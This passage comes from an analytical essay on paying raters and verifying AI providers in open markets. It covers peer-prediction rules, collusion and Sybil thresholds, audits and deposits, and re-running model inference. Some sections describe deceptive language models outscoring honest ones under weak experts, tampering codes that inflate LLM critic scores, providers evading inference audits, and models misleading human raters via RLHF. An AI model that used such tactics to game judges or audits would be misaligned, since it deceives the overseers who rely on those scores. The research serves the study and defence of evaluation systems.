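on a scale from 0 to 1, and equal ratings share the average of their positions. Five stars from someone who has rated nothing else count as 0.5, which is neutral. From someone with nine lower ratings, they count as 0.95. A person who sells five stars to ten businesses and rates nothing else gives each of them only 0.5.

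In simulations using Yelp reviews from Boston and San Francisco, a poorly rated business that bought up to 200 ratings climbed much less under Iolaus than under SumUp, which limits fake accounts but not bought ratings. Bought ratings did more damage than fake accounts, because real users have more connections to the rest of the network. Without any attack, Iolaus was slightly worse than Yelp's own ratings at predicting which of two businesses a user would prefer. In Boston it was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for Yelp's ratings.

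The test assumed that the buyer paid random users, who on average had given fewer than two ratings. A more careful buyer would also pay for low ratings of other things. If an ERC-8004 registry used this rule, a reviewer could give nine dummy agents a score of 0 and the buyer's agent 100, and the buyer's agent would then get 0.95. At Base's median fee, all ten reviews would cost less than three cents. The rule would add little on Bittensor, where each validator's scores must add up to 1, so a higher score for B already means a lower one for someone else.

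## Paying raters by comparing their reports

Peer prediction pays each rater by a formula that compares her report with other people's, so the network doesn't need the right answer. Iolaus, by contrast, interprets a rating by looking at the same person's other ratings.

The simplest formula pays two raters whenever they agree. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 such formulas, traces this one to a 2004 computer game in which two strangers saw the same image and earned points for typing the same label. The game banned some words and paired players at random to prevent collusion. Otherwise, players could all type the same word without looking at the image, just as raters can call every answer "good".

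Paying for agreement also discourages raters from using their expertise. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. Likewise, a physician who notices a dangerous error in a fluent medical answer can expect to lose money by reporting it if she thinks the other raters will miss it.

### Scoring predictions

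*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed the original peer-prediction method to protect people with unpopular opinions. In its example, half of all products are good. Raters like a good product 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time, so 65% of ratings should be positive. A rater who dislikes a product still expects a 54% chance that the next rater will like it. If the network paid her for matching the next rater, she would say that she liked it too.

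Miller and colleagues' network instead turns each report into a forecast of the next one. If a rater reports "disliked", the network forecasts a 54% chance that the next rater will like the product. If she reports "liked", it forecasts 71%. She earns the logarithm of the probability that her forecast gave to the next rater's actual report. These scores are negative, but the network can add a constant to make them positive. If she dislikes the product and the next rater is honest, she earns about 0.07 points more on average by saying so than by lying.

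The rater doesn't have to do this calculation, but the network needs the percentages. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings, which would be unreliable in a market already full of fake accounts.

The method offers some protection against bribes. If a point is worth one token, a provider can buy a false "liked" for slightly more than 0.07 tokens. Miller and colleagues propose multiplying all scores by a constant until raters gain more from honesty than from any outside interest. The network in the example would have to multiply scores by about 15 to withstand a bribe of one token.

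The larger scores also make collusion more rewarding. Honest raters average −0.63 points, but if everyone always reports "liked", each earns −0.34. Multiplying the scores by 15 raises the gain from colluding from 0.29 to about 4.4 tokens per rating. If the network compares raters at random, a group with at least about 8% of the raters earns more by always reporting "liked" than by rating honestly. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) analyses coalitions of limited size more generally.

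Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, works without knowing the percentages in advance. Each rater gives her own answer and predicts how the others will answer. The serum rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", in the words of *creating truth telling* (2016). An answer that a share x of raters chose, when they had predicted a share y on average, earns

ln(x/y)

and a second score rewards accurate predictions. The idea is that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who prefers provider B will therefore expect B to be more popular than the average rater does, and choosing B looks like her best chance of a surprise.

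An attacker with many accounts can make an answer more common than raters predicted. Suppose honest raters choose B 20% of the time and everyone predicts this. If the attacker controls a fifth of all accounts and they all choose B, its share rises to 36%. Each vote for B then earns ln(0.36/0.20), or 0.59 points, and each vote for A earns −0.22. With the usual weighting, everyone also loses 0.07 points for the inaccurate prediction, so the attacker still gains at the honest raters' expense.

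The serum also needs many raters per question. Lehmann points out that checking a prediction that one rater in 16 will say yes takes at least 16 answers. Later versions work with two or three raters, but Lehmann notes that such improvements usually make the formulas more complex.

### Subtracting agreement on unrelated tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, deal with raters who always answer "good" by comparing them on several tasks. In the simplest version, a rater and her peer both judge task 1. She also judges task 2, and the peer judges task 3. Her reward is

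R = A − B

where A is 1 if the two agree on task 1 and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 if her answer on task 2 matches the peer's answer on task 3. Tasks 2 and 3 have nothing to do with each other, so any match between them reflects only how often the two raters say "good".

Suppose half of all answers are good and each of two raters is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they agree on the shared task 68% of the time. They agree on the unrelated tasks 50% of the time, so their average reward is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Two raters who always say "good" get 1 − 1 = 0, and two who toss coins get 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

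In general, if raters are right with probability p and a share q of the answers are good, the average reward is

2(2p − 1)² × q(1 − q)

The final formula printed in the paper omits the factor of 2. When 95% of answers are good, the reward falls from 0.18 to 0.034, because careful raters nearly always say "good" and little of their agreement counts towards the reward. A market with mostly competent providers would have to multiply its payments by about five to reward the same effort equally.

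Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, meaning no rater gains by deviating alone. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays more, even if raters differ in ability or vary their strategy from task to task. Unlike the original method, the rule doesn't require the network to know the percentages exactly.

Individual payments depend heavily on luck. In the balanced example, an honest rater gets 1 for 34% of her ratings, 0 for 50% and −1 for 16%. An open network cannot collect a negative payment from someone who can abandon her account. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that adding 1 to every payment avoids negative payments. But a rater who always reports "good" would then earn 1 per rating, compared with 1.18 for honest work, so anyone could make money from fake accounts without effort, as with the flat fee in the first section. It would be safer to require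 a deposit from each account, or to settle each account's total only after many ratings.

### How many accounts an attacker needs

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters don't know whom the network will compare them with, and therefore don't collude. But someone who owns many accounts doesn't need to know, because he can give all of them the same instructions and wait for the network to compare some of them with each other.

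The table shows the average reward per rating in the balanced example, before subtracting the cost of the work. The last two columns assume that the network picks peers at random and that everyone outside the group is honest.

| What the group's accounts report | Compared with an honest rater | Compared with each other | Average if the group has 10% of accounts | Average if it has 36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
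| Separate honest judgements | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| One honest judgement, repeated | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| A secret rule unrelated to quality | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| The opposite of one honest judgement | −0.18 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Always "good" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Submitting the same judgement from several accounts is profitable however many accounts a person uses. Two accounts with the same owner always agree on a shared task and match half the time on unrelated ones, so they earn 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 when compared with each other. Even if the network never compares them, the owner gets paid twice for working once. The ratings are still honest, but a provider's score that appears to reflect twenty people's opinions may reflect only one person's.

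The secret rule requires no judgement. For example, the accounts could report "good" whenever a task's identification number is even. Their reports always match each other but match honest raters' reports only by chance, so a group with a share x of the accounts earns 0.50x per rating. This exceeds the 0.18 from honest work when x is more than 36%. If the time and effort of honest work are valued at 0.10 per rating, honest raters gain only 0.08, and the secret rule pays better when x is above 16%.

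These thresholds apply to a group deciding whether to collude or work honestly. Honest raters are affected sooner, because they earn nothing when the network compares them with a colluder. Once colluders have about 26% of the accounts, or 12% if honest work costs 0.10, they earn more than the honest raters in the same market. Honest raters then have a reason to leave, and each one who leaves increases the colluders' share.

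These figures depend on the example's assumptions. Raters who are right 90% of the time would earn 0.32 from each other, and the group would need 64% of the accounts before the secret rule paid better than free honest work. It would need a smaller share if raters were less accurate or most answers were good. The calculation also ignores the cost of opening accounts and anything the group gains from changing the scores. A group that wants to promote one provider could lie about only that provider and cover the loss with its profits from repeated judgements elsewhere.

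Raters can follow such a rule without conspiring. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), one of several papers that generalise the approach, mentions that raters may do better by coordinating on a signal that the designer didn't intend. For example, raters choosing the better of two chatbot answers can easily see which is longer. Those who always choose the longer one earn 0.50 when paired with each other, nearly three times as much as careful readers.

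Later generalisations include correlated agreement, which accounts for which answers tend to occur together. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several rules on three million peer assessments from the online-course platform edX. They examined how much the rules would reward effort and what would happen if students coordinated on signals that carry little information.

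Some designs address fake accounts directly. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) considers one person who controls several identities, up to all but one of the total. It looks for the cheapest payments under which he earns the most in total by reporting truthfully. Such payments would remove his reason to lie, but not necessarily his reason to open more accounts.

*It Takes Two* (2024) proposes peer prediction for the computers that verify work on blockchains. It accounts for colluders who make side payments to each other, but reports difficulties in designing rules for colluders who also share what they have observed. Someone who owns all the accounts knows what each of them has observed, so protection against Sybil attacks requires rules that work even when colluders share their observations.

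All these rules also assume that raters cannot copy each other's reports, so a network would need sealed submissions.

### An experiment with sweets

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on how people respond to peer prediction. Nearly 2,000 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played 861 games. The players are children visiting one of two houses on Halloween, and they don't know which one. One house gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise give out gummy bears. Each player privately receives a sweet and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays the players according to everyone's claims.

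Gao and colleagues tested four versions of a peer-prediction rule by Jurca and Faltings. Telling the truth was an equilibrium in all four. The same three or four players stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Players in a fifth group each played alone and received a flat $0.90 per round. A player's bonus was the average of her payments over all rounds.

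| Payment rule | Pay if all make the same claim | Average pay if all are truthful | Games that ended with players ignoring their sweets in a fixed pattern | Games that ended with all players truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "M&M's" pays best | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | 46% all "M&M's" | 5% or fewer |
| 2. Both claims pay equally | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% all "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
| 3. Three against one pays best | $0.80 | $0.90 | Under 5% three against one | None |
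| 4. Identical claims pay badly | $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% all "M&M's" | None |

Under the first rule, a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to that claim during the game. The second rule paid the same for either sweet, which was meant to make coordination harder. But gummy bears were slightly more common overall, at 55%, and players noticed this and settled on claiming them.

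The last two rules mostly stopped players from settling on a fixed pattern, but didn't make them honest. More than half of the players under the third rule used a strategy close to random guessing, perhaps because the payments were hard to understand. Only 20% were truthful throughout under the third rule, and 16% under the fourth. With flat pay, two thirds were truthful throughout, although lying would not have reduced their pay.

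*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) suggests that the dishonesty may be partly due to there being several equilibria. This explanation fits the first two rules better than the fourth, where telling the truth paid more than three times as much as making identical claims, yet no group settled on it.

The experiment's comparison favours flat pay, since reading the name of a sweet takes no effort. A rater who has to compare two long answers can save time by clicking at random, and flat pay gives her no reason not to. The flat-pay players also had nobody to imitate. In a large market, a rater would rarely meet the same two strangers 20 times in a row. On the other hand, the players couldn't communicate, while raters in a crypto market can easily set up a group chat. The experiment didn't test the multi-task rule, under which always making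 the same claim would have earned nothing.

Lehmann's review finds the evidence for peer prediction in general too sparse and weak to recommend using it yet. The main problem is complexity, because incentives don't work on people who don't understand them. Most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum avoided this by telling participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the formula. This was often effective. In one experiment, people who really had to donate gave 44% of their earnings. People answering hypothetically said they would give 77%, but only 47% if they were told that the truth paid best. But such results show the effect of the statement, not of the formula. A market that pays through a public smart contract couldn't rely on the statement for long, since anyone could read the code and work out when lying pays.

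The more encouraging results come from comparing people's reports with those of a reference group they have reason to trust. In an experiment Lehmann describes, 1,284 people made forecasts, and some earned more the closer they came to the median forecast of a separate team of proven forecasters. People paid this way were more accurate than those on flat pay, and about as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes. An open market would first have to find such a team and make sure no rater could influence it.

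### Language models that predict each other

Language models can apply complicated formulas to long written answers, which human raters could hardly do. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to judge models when no stronger model is available to check them. Several participant models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer (the target) is, first without and then with a second participant's answer (the source) to read. The source scores

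ln P(target | source) − ln P(target)

so if reading the source's answer makes the target's answer twice as likely in the expert's estimate, the source earns ln 2, or 0.69. Every participant takes both roles in turn. The expert doesn't have to know the right answer. It only has to notice what helps it predict.

The experiments used models ranging in size from 135 million to 405 billion parameters, and 37,079 questions from 85 fields. In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, using the peer-prediction scores to choose the preferred answer in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an LLM judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

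Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. LLM judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction tended to improve as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. They explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it depends more on what it reads. A misleading answer therefore lowers its source's score more. They found the same trend with a model that had learned to mislead people from ordinary training on human feedback.

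The expert apparently has to be weak. Another test, on participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was correct. A correlation of 0 means the score carries no information about correctness, and a negative one means wrong answers tend to score higher.

| Size of the expert or judge (parameters) | Correlation for peer prediction | Correlation for the LLM judge |
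|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations look low even for good scores, because each answer is either right or wrong. But the change of sign matters, since a market with a 7-billion-parameter expert would have paid more for wrong answers. Size explains only part of this. When they compared an honest and a deceptive version of the same model across 36 combinations of expert and participant, the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the combination. The best result came from an expert larger than the participants. The researchers recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers, so a network would still need some trusted answers to set up the system.

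The method also works better in some fields than others. Average scores correlated with average accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Markets that pay for opinions about style or helpfulness are closer to the humanities.

The paper's theorems show that a model cannot gain by deceiving on its own, but they explicitly exclude collusion. An appendix tests groups of four copies of the same model, with one, two or three of them told to deceive. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, a lone deceiver lost to the honest models, but two or three deceivers outscored them. According to the text, an expert of 360 million parameters could still detect deception by a majority, but the results caption says that different measurements disagreed when three of the four models deceived. In a separate comparison, a single model would still have gained,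 on the whole, by switching to honesty.

Each of these deceivers had only been told to deceive, and none was trying to raise the others' scores, so they were not really colluding. Real colluders could agree on the same false answer in nearly the same words, which would make each answer very easy to predict from the others. A provider could do this by entering one model under several accounts. The appendix doesn't test either case, so it probably underestimates what a coalition could achieve.

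### Asking whether two answers share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a simpler question that any commercial language model can answer. Their critic, a language model, reads two texts and decides whether they are responses to the same source, such as two summaries of one article. Some pairs really do share a source, and others are shuffled. The score is

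TPR + TNR − 1

where TPR is the share of real pairs that the critic recognises and TNR the share of shuffled pairs that it rejects. If it recognises 80% of real pairs and rejects 70% of shuffled ones, the score is 0.50. This is the same as subtracting the 30% of shuffled pairs that it wrongly accepts from the 80%, so the score follows the same logic as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Two models that write the same vague summary of every article get nothing, because their shuffled pairs look as similar as their real ones.

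The score is an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much one text reveals about another. A model that garbles or leaves out part of what it has read can't increase the true mutual information between its text and an honest peer's. Robertson and Koyejo use a form of the measure with an upper limit. They prove that the usual unlimited form can, in the worst case, require exponentially more samples before a high value is reliable.

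The tests covered translations, summaries and peer reviews from ten datasets, with about 30 strategies per dataset, ranging from faithful summaries to lazy or deliberately distorted ones. The critic had to score a pair of faithful responses above a pair in which one was lazy or distorted. It succeeded 73% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The same language model succeeded 66% of the time when used as an ordinary judge with access to the source. On peer reviews of scientific papers, the critic reached only 54%. A review contains very little of the paper's content, and two honest reviewers may notice different things.

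Robertson and Koyejo then tampered with summaries of Reddit posts in four ways: changing the case of every fifth letter, adding formatting tags, adding rows of X's, and inserting short codes derived from the context. The critic's success rate fell from 77% to between 71% and 76%. The judge's success rate was 54% to 67% with the source and 46% to 51% without it.

The tampering also raised the critic's scores in all four cases, by 0.03 to 0.11 points, and the largest increase came from the inserted codes. A market could still rank most responses correctly, but if it paid by score, everyone would have a reason to add the codes. If two models derive the same code from the same post, they are using something very like the secret rule that let fake accounts submit matching reports with no real information in them.

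The proof doesn't cover this kind of cooperation, because it assumes that each model can alter only what it has seen and shares no hidden source of randomness with the others. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they didn't test models that deliberately maximise their overlap, for example by including every detail of the source whether or not it helps the reader. A provider with ten accounts could have them all include the same trivial details, and the critic would correctly conclude that the ten answers came from the same source.

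## Checking a random sample of ratings

A network that pays raters by comparing their reports cannot distinguish honest agreement from coordinated false reports. Audit sampling avoids this problem by checking a random share of ratings against trusted answers. A single audit can expose a false rating even if a thousand accounts agree on it.

### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a rater earns a payment w for each rating, backs it with a deposit D, and loses both if she fails an audit. The network audits a share a of ratings, and an audit catches a bad one with probability d. Cheating then costs her a × d × (w + D) on average, so honest work pays better when

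a × d × (w + D) > g

where g is what she gains by cheating.

Suppose a rater is paid 1 token to choose between two answers, and judging them properly takes effort worth 0.30 tokens. A rater who guesses saves that effort and passes an audit half the time, but loses the payment and a deposit of D tokens if they fail. If the network audits 5% of ratings, guessing is unprofitable when 0.05 × 0.5 × (1 + D) > 0.30, which requires a deposit above 11 tokens. If it audited only 1%, the deposit would have to exceed 59 tokens. Without a deposit, the network would have to audit more than 60% of ratings, and so redo most of the work itself.

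*Weight Copying in Bittensor* suggests the same trade-off for Bittensor's validators. If the network inserted tests with probability p and set penalties in proportion to 1/p, coalitions would gain nothing from dishonest work. The paper leaves this for future work, and Bittensor would first need a way to confiscate stake.

A deposit large enough to stop raters from skipping the reading may still be too small to stop bribery. With a deposit of 11 tokens and audits that catch every false rating they check, a false rating costs the rater 0.05 × 12 = 0.60 tokens on average. A rater who has already read the answers therefore gains by accepting any bribe above 0.60. One who skips the reading saves 0.30, so a bribe above 0.30 is enough. To deter her from accepting a bribe of 5 tokens, the deposit would have to exceed 105 tokens.

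### Who can afford a deposit

An open network cannot collect a fine from a rater who has abandoned her account, so it can take only what it already holds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spot Check Equivalence* that harsh enough penalties would motivate raters even with very few checks, but that in most applications pay cannot fall below zero. A network can get around that limit by requiring raters to put down a deposit, which it can keep as a penalty.

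Each rating needs its own deposit. If a single deposit of 11 tokens backs 100 ratings that the network has yet to audit, a rater who guesses them all saves 30 tokens of effort. She loses at most the deposit and the pay for the two or three ratings that fail the audit, about 13.5 tokens on average.

Withholding pay can replace a deposit. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), which used crowdworkers to check automatically extracted statements, describes putting one question with a known answer in each set and paying nothing for the set if the worker gets it wrong. With ten questions at 1 token each, a guesser saves effort worth 3 tokens but loses 5 tokens of pay on average. However, an honest worker who makes a mistake on the known-answer question also loses the whole set's pay.

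Deposits favour people with savings. If audits take a week to settle, someone who does 100 ratings a week has to lock up 1,100 tokens to earn 100. One honest mistake costs her 12 tokens, which is what she earns from 17 ratings after subtracting the cost of her effort. A poorer rater might let an operator pay her deposit and then control her account, much as Idena's operators did.

According to Sapien's *Proof of Quality*, the tasks a contributor can take on the data-labelling network depend on how much she stakes and for how long. Gonka, a network that pays hosts to run AI models, has looser rules and required no deposit for its first 180 epochs (about 180 days). By default, a host now keeps 20% of its voting weight without a deposit and must back the other 80% with tokens, according to Gonka's *Collateral*. These concessions help newcomers but leave the network with less to confiscate.

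### Questions with known answers

A network can write test questions in advance and mix them with ordinary work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied such tests for the comparisons used to train language models. Careful people often prefer different answers, so disagreement alone doesn't reveal a lack of effort. The researchers conclude that test questions should have a highly certain answer and look like ordinary ones. In experiments on Prolific, a site for paid studies, such questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to give a particular response.

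In the researchers' model, the company pays a bonus to raters who pass a test based on n questions. The loss from being unable to observe effort directly shrinks slowly as n grows, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so halving it takes almost four times as many questions.

Raters who share their questions can learn which ones are tests. Suppose the network has 1,000 test questions and draws from them at random for 5% of its tasks. A group that has done 40,000 ratings will have seen about 59% of the test questions at least twice. If ordinary questions rarely reach two members, the group can infer that repeated questions are tests, answer those carefully and guess the rest. The effective audit rate drops to about 2%, and the deposit needed rises from 11 to about 29.

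The network can retire each test after one use, but then it must keep paying experts to write new ones. It can also audit a random sample of ratings after raters submit them, so that raters have no tests to recognise. A trusted judge must then check every rating in the sample. If a rating costs one token and the judge charges 20 tokens per check, auditing 5% of ratings adds an average of one token per rating, which doubles the price.

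Tests written in advance also do little against bribery. A rater bribed by provider B can answer every test honestly and lie only about B. To catch her, the network has to audit her ratings of B's actual answers.

### Re-running a computation

Some audits can compare outputs instead of relying on anyone's opinion. If a provider claims to run a particular public model, a checker can run the same model on the same question and compare the results. The provider has a reason to secretly substitute a compressed version of the model, which is cheaper to run.

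Even honest runs differ slightly because computers round numbers in different ways. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), and produced 80 different answers. In the paper's method, the provider and the checker use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly. When a token doesn't match, the checker measures how far it fell short of the one the checker would have chosen.

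On the hardest of three models, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a version compressed to 4 bits from an unaltered one after 300 tokens, but needed about 1,000 tokens to do so with at most 1% false alarms. Detecting a subtler way to save money, storing the model's working memory at lower precision, took up to 10,000 tokens. When the provider and checker used different hardware, the standard test missed a small increase in the randomness setting even at 10,000 tokens, although combining the scores differently helped with such small deviations. The checker can process a finished answer three to five times faster than the provider generated it. At a few dollars per million tokens, checking 10,000 tokens costs a few cents.

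A 1% false-alarm rate is still too high for automatic confiscation. A network that tested 1,000 honest providers a day would accuse about ten of them, so it should require repeated failures before confiscating anything.

Karvonen and colleagues also audited five public services that offered the model Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's output was close to the uncompressed model's, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of their divergence. The audit can detect that a service departs from the reference, but a departure doesn't prove that the service is cheating or that its answers are worse.

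These tests used a setting that always picks the most likely token, so they didn't need the providers' cooperation. A dishonest provider could pass them by running the proper model only for requests with that setting. Auditing ordinary requests requires the provider to accept the checker's seed. Outsiders also can't re-run a model whose weights are secret.

Papers on other systems report similar overheads, but from their own tests. *VeriLLM* (2025) reports that checking takes 0.78% of the time needed to generate answers, although its breakdown of a single request puts the figure at 3.5%. In its ten-computer test network, reducing the share of work sampled from 1% to 0.2% raised the rate of missed cheating from under 0.01% to 1.6%. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports detecting changes to the model, prompt or precision with 100% accuracy and no false alarms, but Karvonen and colleagues say its single threshold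 fails to detect compression. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model across strangers' computers, using TOPLOC to check their work up to 100 times faster than they produced it and penalising invalid batches.

A rating market could use the same method if its raters were language models. It would publish one judge model, require everyone to use it, and re-run a sample of ratings. That would stop raters from substituting a cheaper model or inventing scores. But proving that raters had run the chosen judge would not show that its judgement was good, and the market would be paying many raters for the same model's opinion.

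### Auditing a judgement

Auditing a human opinion requires a second judge who is more trusted than the first. Careful people will sometimes disagree with that judge. Suppose an honest rater disagrees on 30% of questions. If the network audits 5% of ratings and takes a deposit of 11 tokens, she loses 0.18 tokens per rating on average. After accounting for her effort, she keeps 0.52, less than the 0.70 kept by a rater who guesses.

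The deterrent to guessing depends on the difference between the two failure rates, here 50% for guessers and 30% for honest raters. The deposit would have to exceed 29 tokens before honest work paid better than guessing, and the honest rater would then keep only about 0.25 tokens per rating. She could earn more by learning to predict the judge's taste, but the market would then be paying many raters to imitate one person. A physician who spots an error that the judge has missed would also lose her deposit.

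A network would be fairer if it penalised raters for a poor record instead of a single disagreement. It could penalise those who fail more than 40% of 60 audits, and would then misclassify only about one in twenty honest raters and one in twenty cheats. At an audit rate of 5%, though, 60 audits take about 1,200 ratings, and a cheat could abandon the account before then.

Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, found another way to reduce the work of trusted judges. They studied students who grade each other's assignments while teaching assistants check some of the grades. If 80% of assignments are good, and students and assistants are each right 80% of the time, a student who always reports "good" matches the assistant 68% of the time, the same as a student who reads carefully, so no fixed audit rate can reward effort. The researchers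 prove that letting the rate depend on the reported grade needs less trusted work than a fixed rate and succeeds in more cases. A market that takes deposits could, for example, audit "good" verdicts more often than "bad" ones.

### Adding peer prediction

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found that using peer prediction for the ratings that nobody audits can require more trusted checks than paying a fixed sum for those ratings. Peer prediction is therefore not a sure way to reduce the number of trusted checks, which are expensive.

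Their argument depends on a shortcut that everyone can see without effort, such as the length of an answer. In the balanced example above, careful raters earn 0.18 from each other, raters who always choose the longer answer earn 0.50, and careful work costs 0.10. If the network scores audits by the same formula, and the trusted judge is as accurate as a careful rater, an audit pays an average of 0.18 to a careful rater and 0 to a rater who goes by length.

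If unaudited ratings earn a fixed sum, a rater does better by working carefully once the network audits more than 0.10/0.18, or 56%, of ratings, whatever the other raters do. If unaudited ratings earn peer-prediction rewards, raters do better if they all follow the shortcut, until the network audits 84% of ratings. Multiplying every reward by ten lowers the first threshold to about 6% but the second only to 66%, because it also raises the reward for the shortcut.

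Gao and colleagues prove that the combination needs at least as many checks as the simpler scheme if, with free effort and no checks, following the shortcut would be stable and would pay every rater more than honesty. Most of the peer-prediction rules they examined meet this condition if the network uses a suitable formula for its checks. They also hold the combination to a demanding standard, since honesty must be the best outcome for all raters. If raters would settle on honesty anyway, peer prediction might need no checks. Gao and colleagues also report that the simpler scheme worked in a large university class over three years.

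Xu and colleagues aim to "refute, or at least qualify" the 2016 paper's subtitle, "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". That subtitle no longer appears in a later version, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Xu and colleagues object that the original model fixes the size of the rewards, adds them up question by question, and gives lazy raters a signal on which they all agree perfectly. Larger rewards would reduce the number of checks needed, and paying raters by rank can motivate them more cheaply.

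In simulations by Xu and colleagues with 50 raters and 500 tasks, peer prediction motivated a moderate level of effort about as well as checking half of all tasks. Simple payment for agreement did as well as checking more than 60%. But the simulations leave out collusion and shared shortcuts, because the simulated raters reported honestly and those who made no effort guessed independently at random. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that signals that take little effort to pick up are common in practice, and give the example of raters who reward language models for sounding authoritative. Payment by rank also invites fake accounts, because each account that deliberately does badly improves the rank of its owner's main account.

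In an open rating market, raters can talk to each other and see which answer is longer, so the original warning seems more relevant than the reply.

### Who audits the auditors

A network can reduce the number of trusted checks by checking ratings in layers. If auditors check 5% of a million ratings and a trusted judge rechecks 5% of the audits, the judge examines only 2,500. A scheme by Goel and Faltings, which Zarkoob and colleagues describe, similarly tests a small group of raters on questions with known answers and then uses their reports to assess everyone else.

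Each layer of checking adds people who can be bribed. A rater who stands to lose 12 tokens would pay an auditor up to 12 to pass her. If the judge rechecks 5% of audits and catches every false one, an auditor who earns 1 token per audit needs a deposit of more than 239 tokens to be better off refusing a 12-token bribe. If auditors keep part of the deposits they confiscate, they may also fail honest raters for profit. The chain of checks has to end with somebody who is trusted without a deposit, and that person has much the same power as a company that manages its own raters.

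Auditors may also stop looking if they rarely find anything. Suppose an audit costs 0.30 tokens of effort, catches half of all guesses, and earns the auditor the full 12 tokens when it does. Auditing then pays only if at least 5% of ratings are guesses. When cheating falls below that level, auditors lose interest and cheating can return. The network can plant bad ratings to test auditors, but it then needs a supply that they cannot recognise as planted.

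Gonka's hosts check one another's computations and must show that they have done so before collecting their rewards. According to Gonka's *Rewards*, each host seals a secret number before an epoch begins, much as Bittensor's validators seal their scores, and that number determines which answers the host must check. Other hosts therefore cannot predict the selection, and the host cannot switch to easier answers afterwards. A host that gives too many invalid answers or misses more than about 10% of requests loses its rewards for the epoch and part of its deposit. Gonka's documentation doesn't give an audit rate or the number of hosts that have failed, so it doesn't show how well the checks work.

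Sapien deals in human judgements, which are harder to check. Its contributors can lose their stake if other contributors reject their work, so the penalty depends on peer opinion instead of a trusted answer. According to Sapien, the customer in its first live test, which reviewed image labels, received a record of rewards and confiscated stakes. Giving the customer this record does not let outsiders examine the results.

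Sapien has announced that it is closing its original task app and moving to a system that mainly verifies existing data. After 195 million tasks, it wrote that it had learned how difficult quality is to measure. In its newsletter, Sapien said it was an open engineering question whether its consensus method "produces useful signals on messy, real datasets". Sapien says that in the new system the buyer writes the scoring rules and chooses the pool of reviewers. A buyer who knows the reviewers has less to fear from fake accounts, but anyone else who relies on the ratings has to trust the buyer.

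## When the judged models shape their own feedback

Deposits and audits deter raters from lying or scoring answers they haven't read. But raters who read every answer and report their opinions honestly can still give misleading scores if the systems they judge have learned to influence them.

Training may push a model towards whatever raters like. A provider may tune its program to a known automatic scorer, or give better answers to test questions than to customers' questions. An LLM judge may prefer answers that resemble its own.

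### Approval without correctness

Developers rarely ask people to score every answer during training. Instead, they train a reward model to predict what raters would prefer, then train the main model to score highly on it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects real raters.

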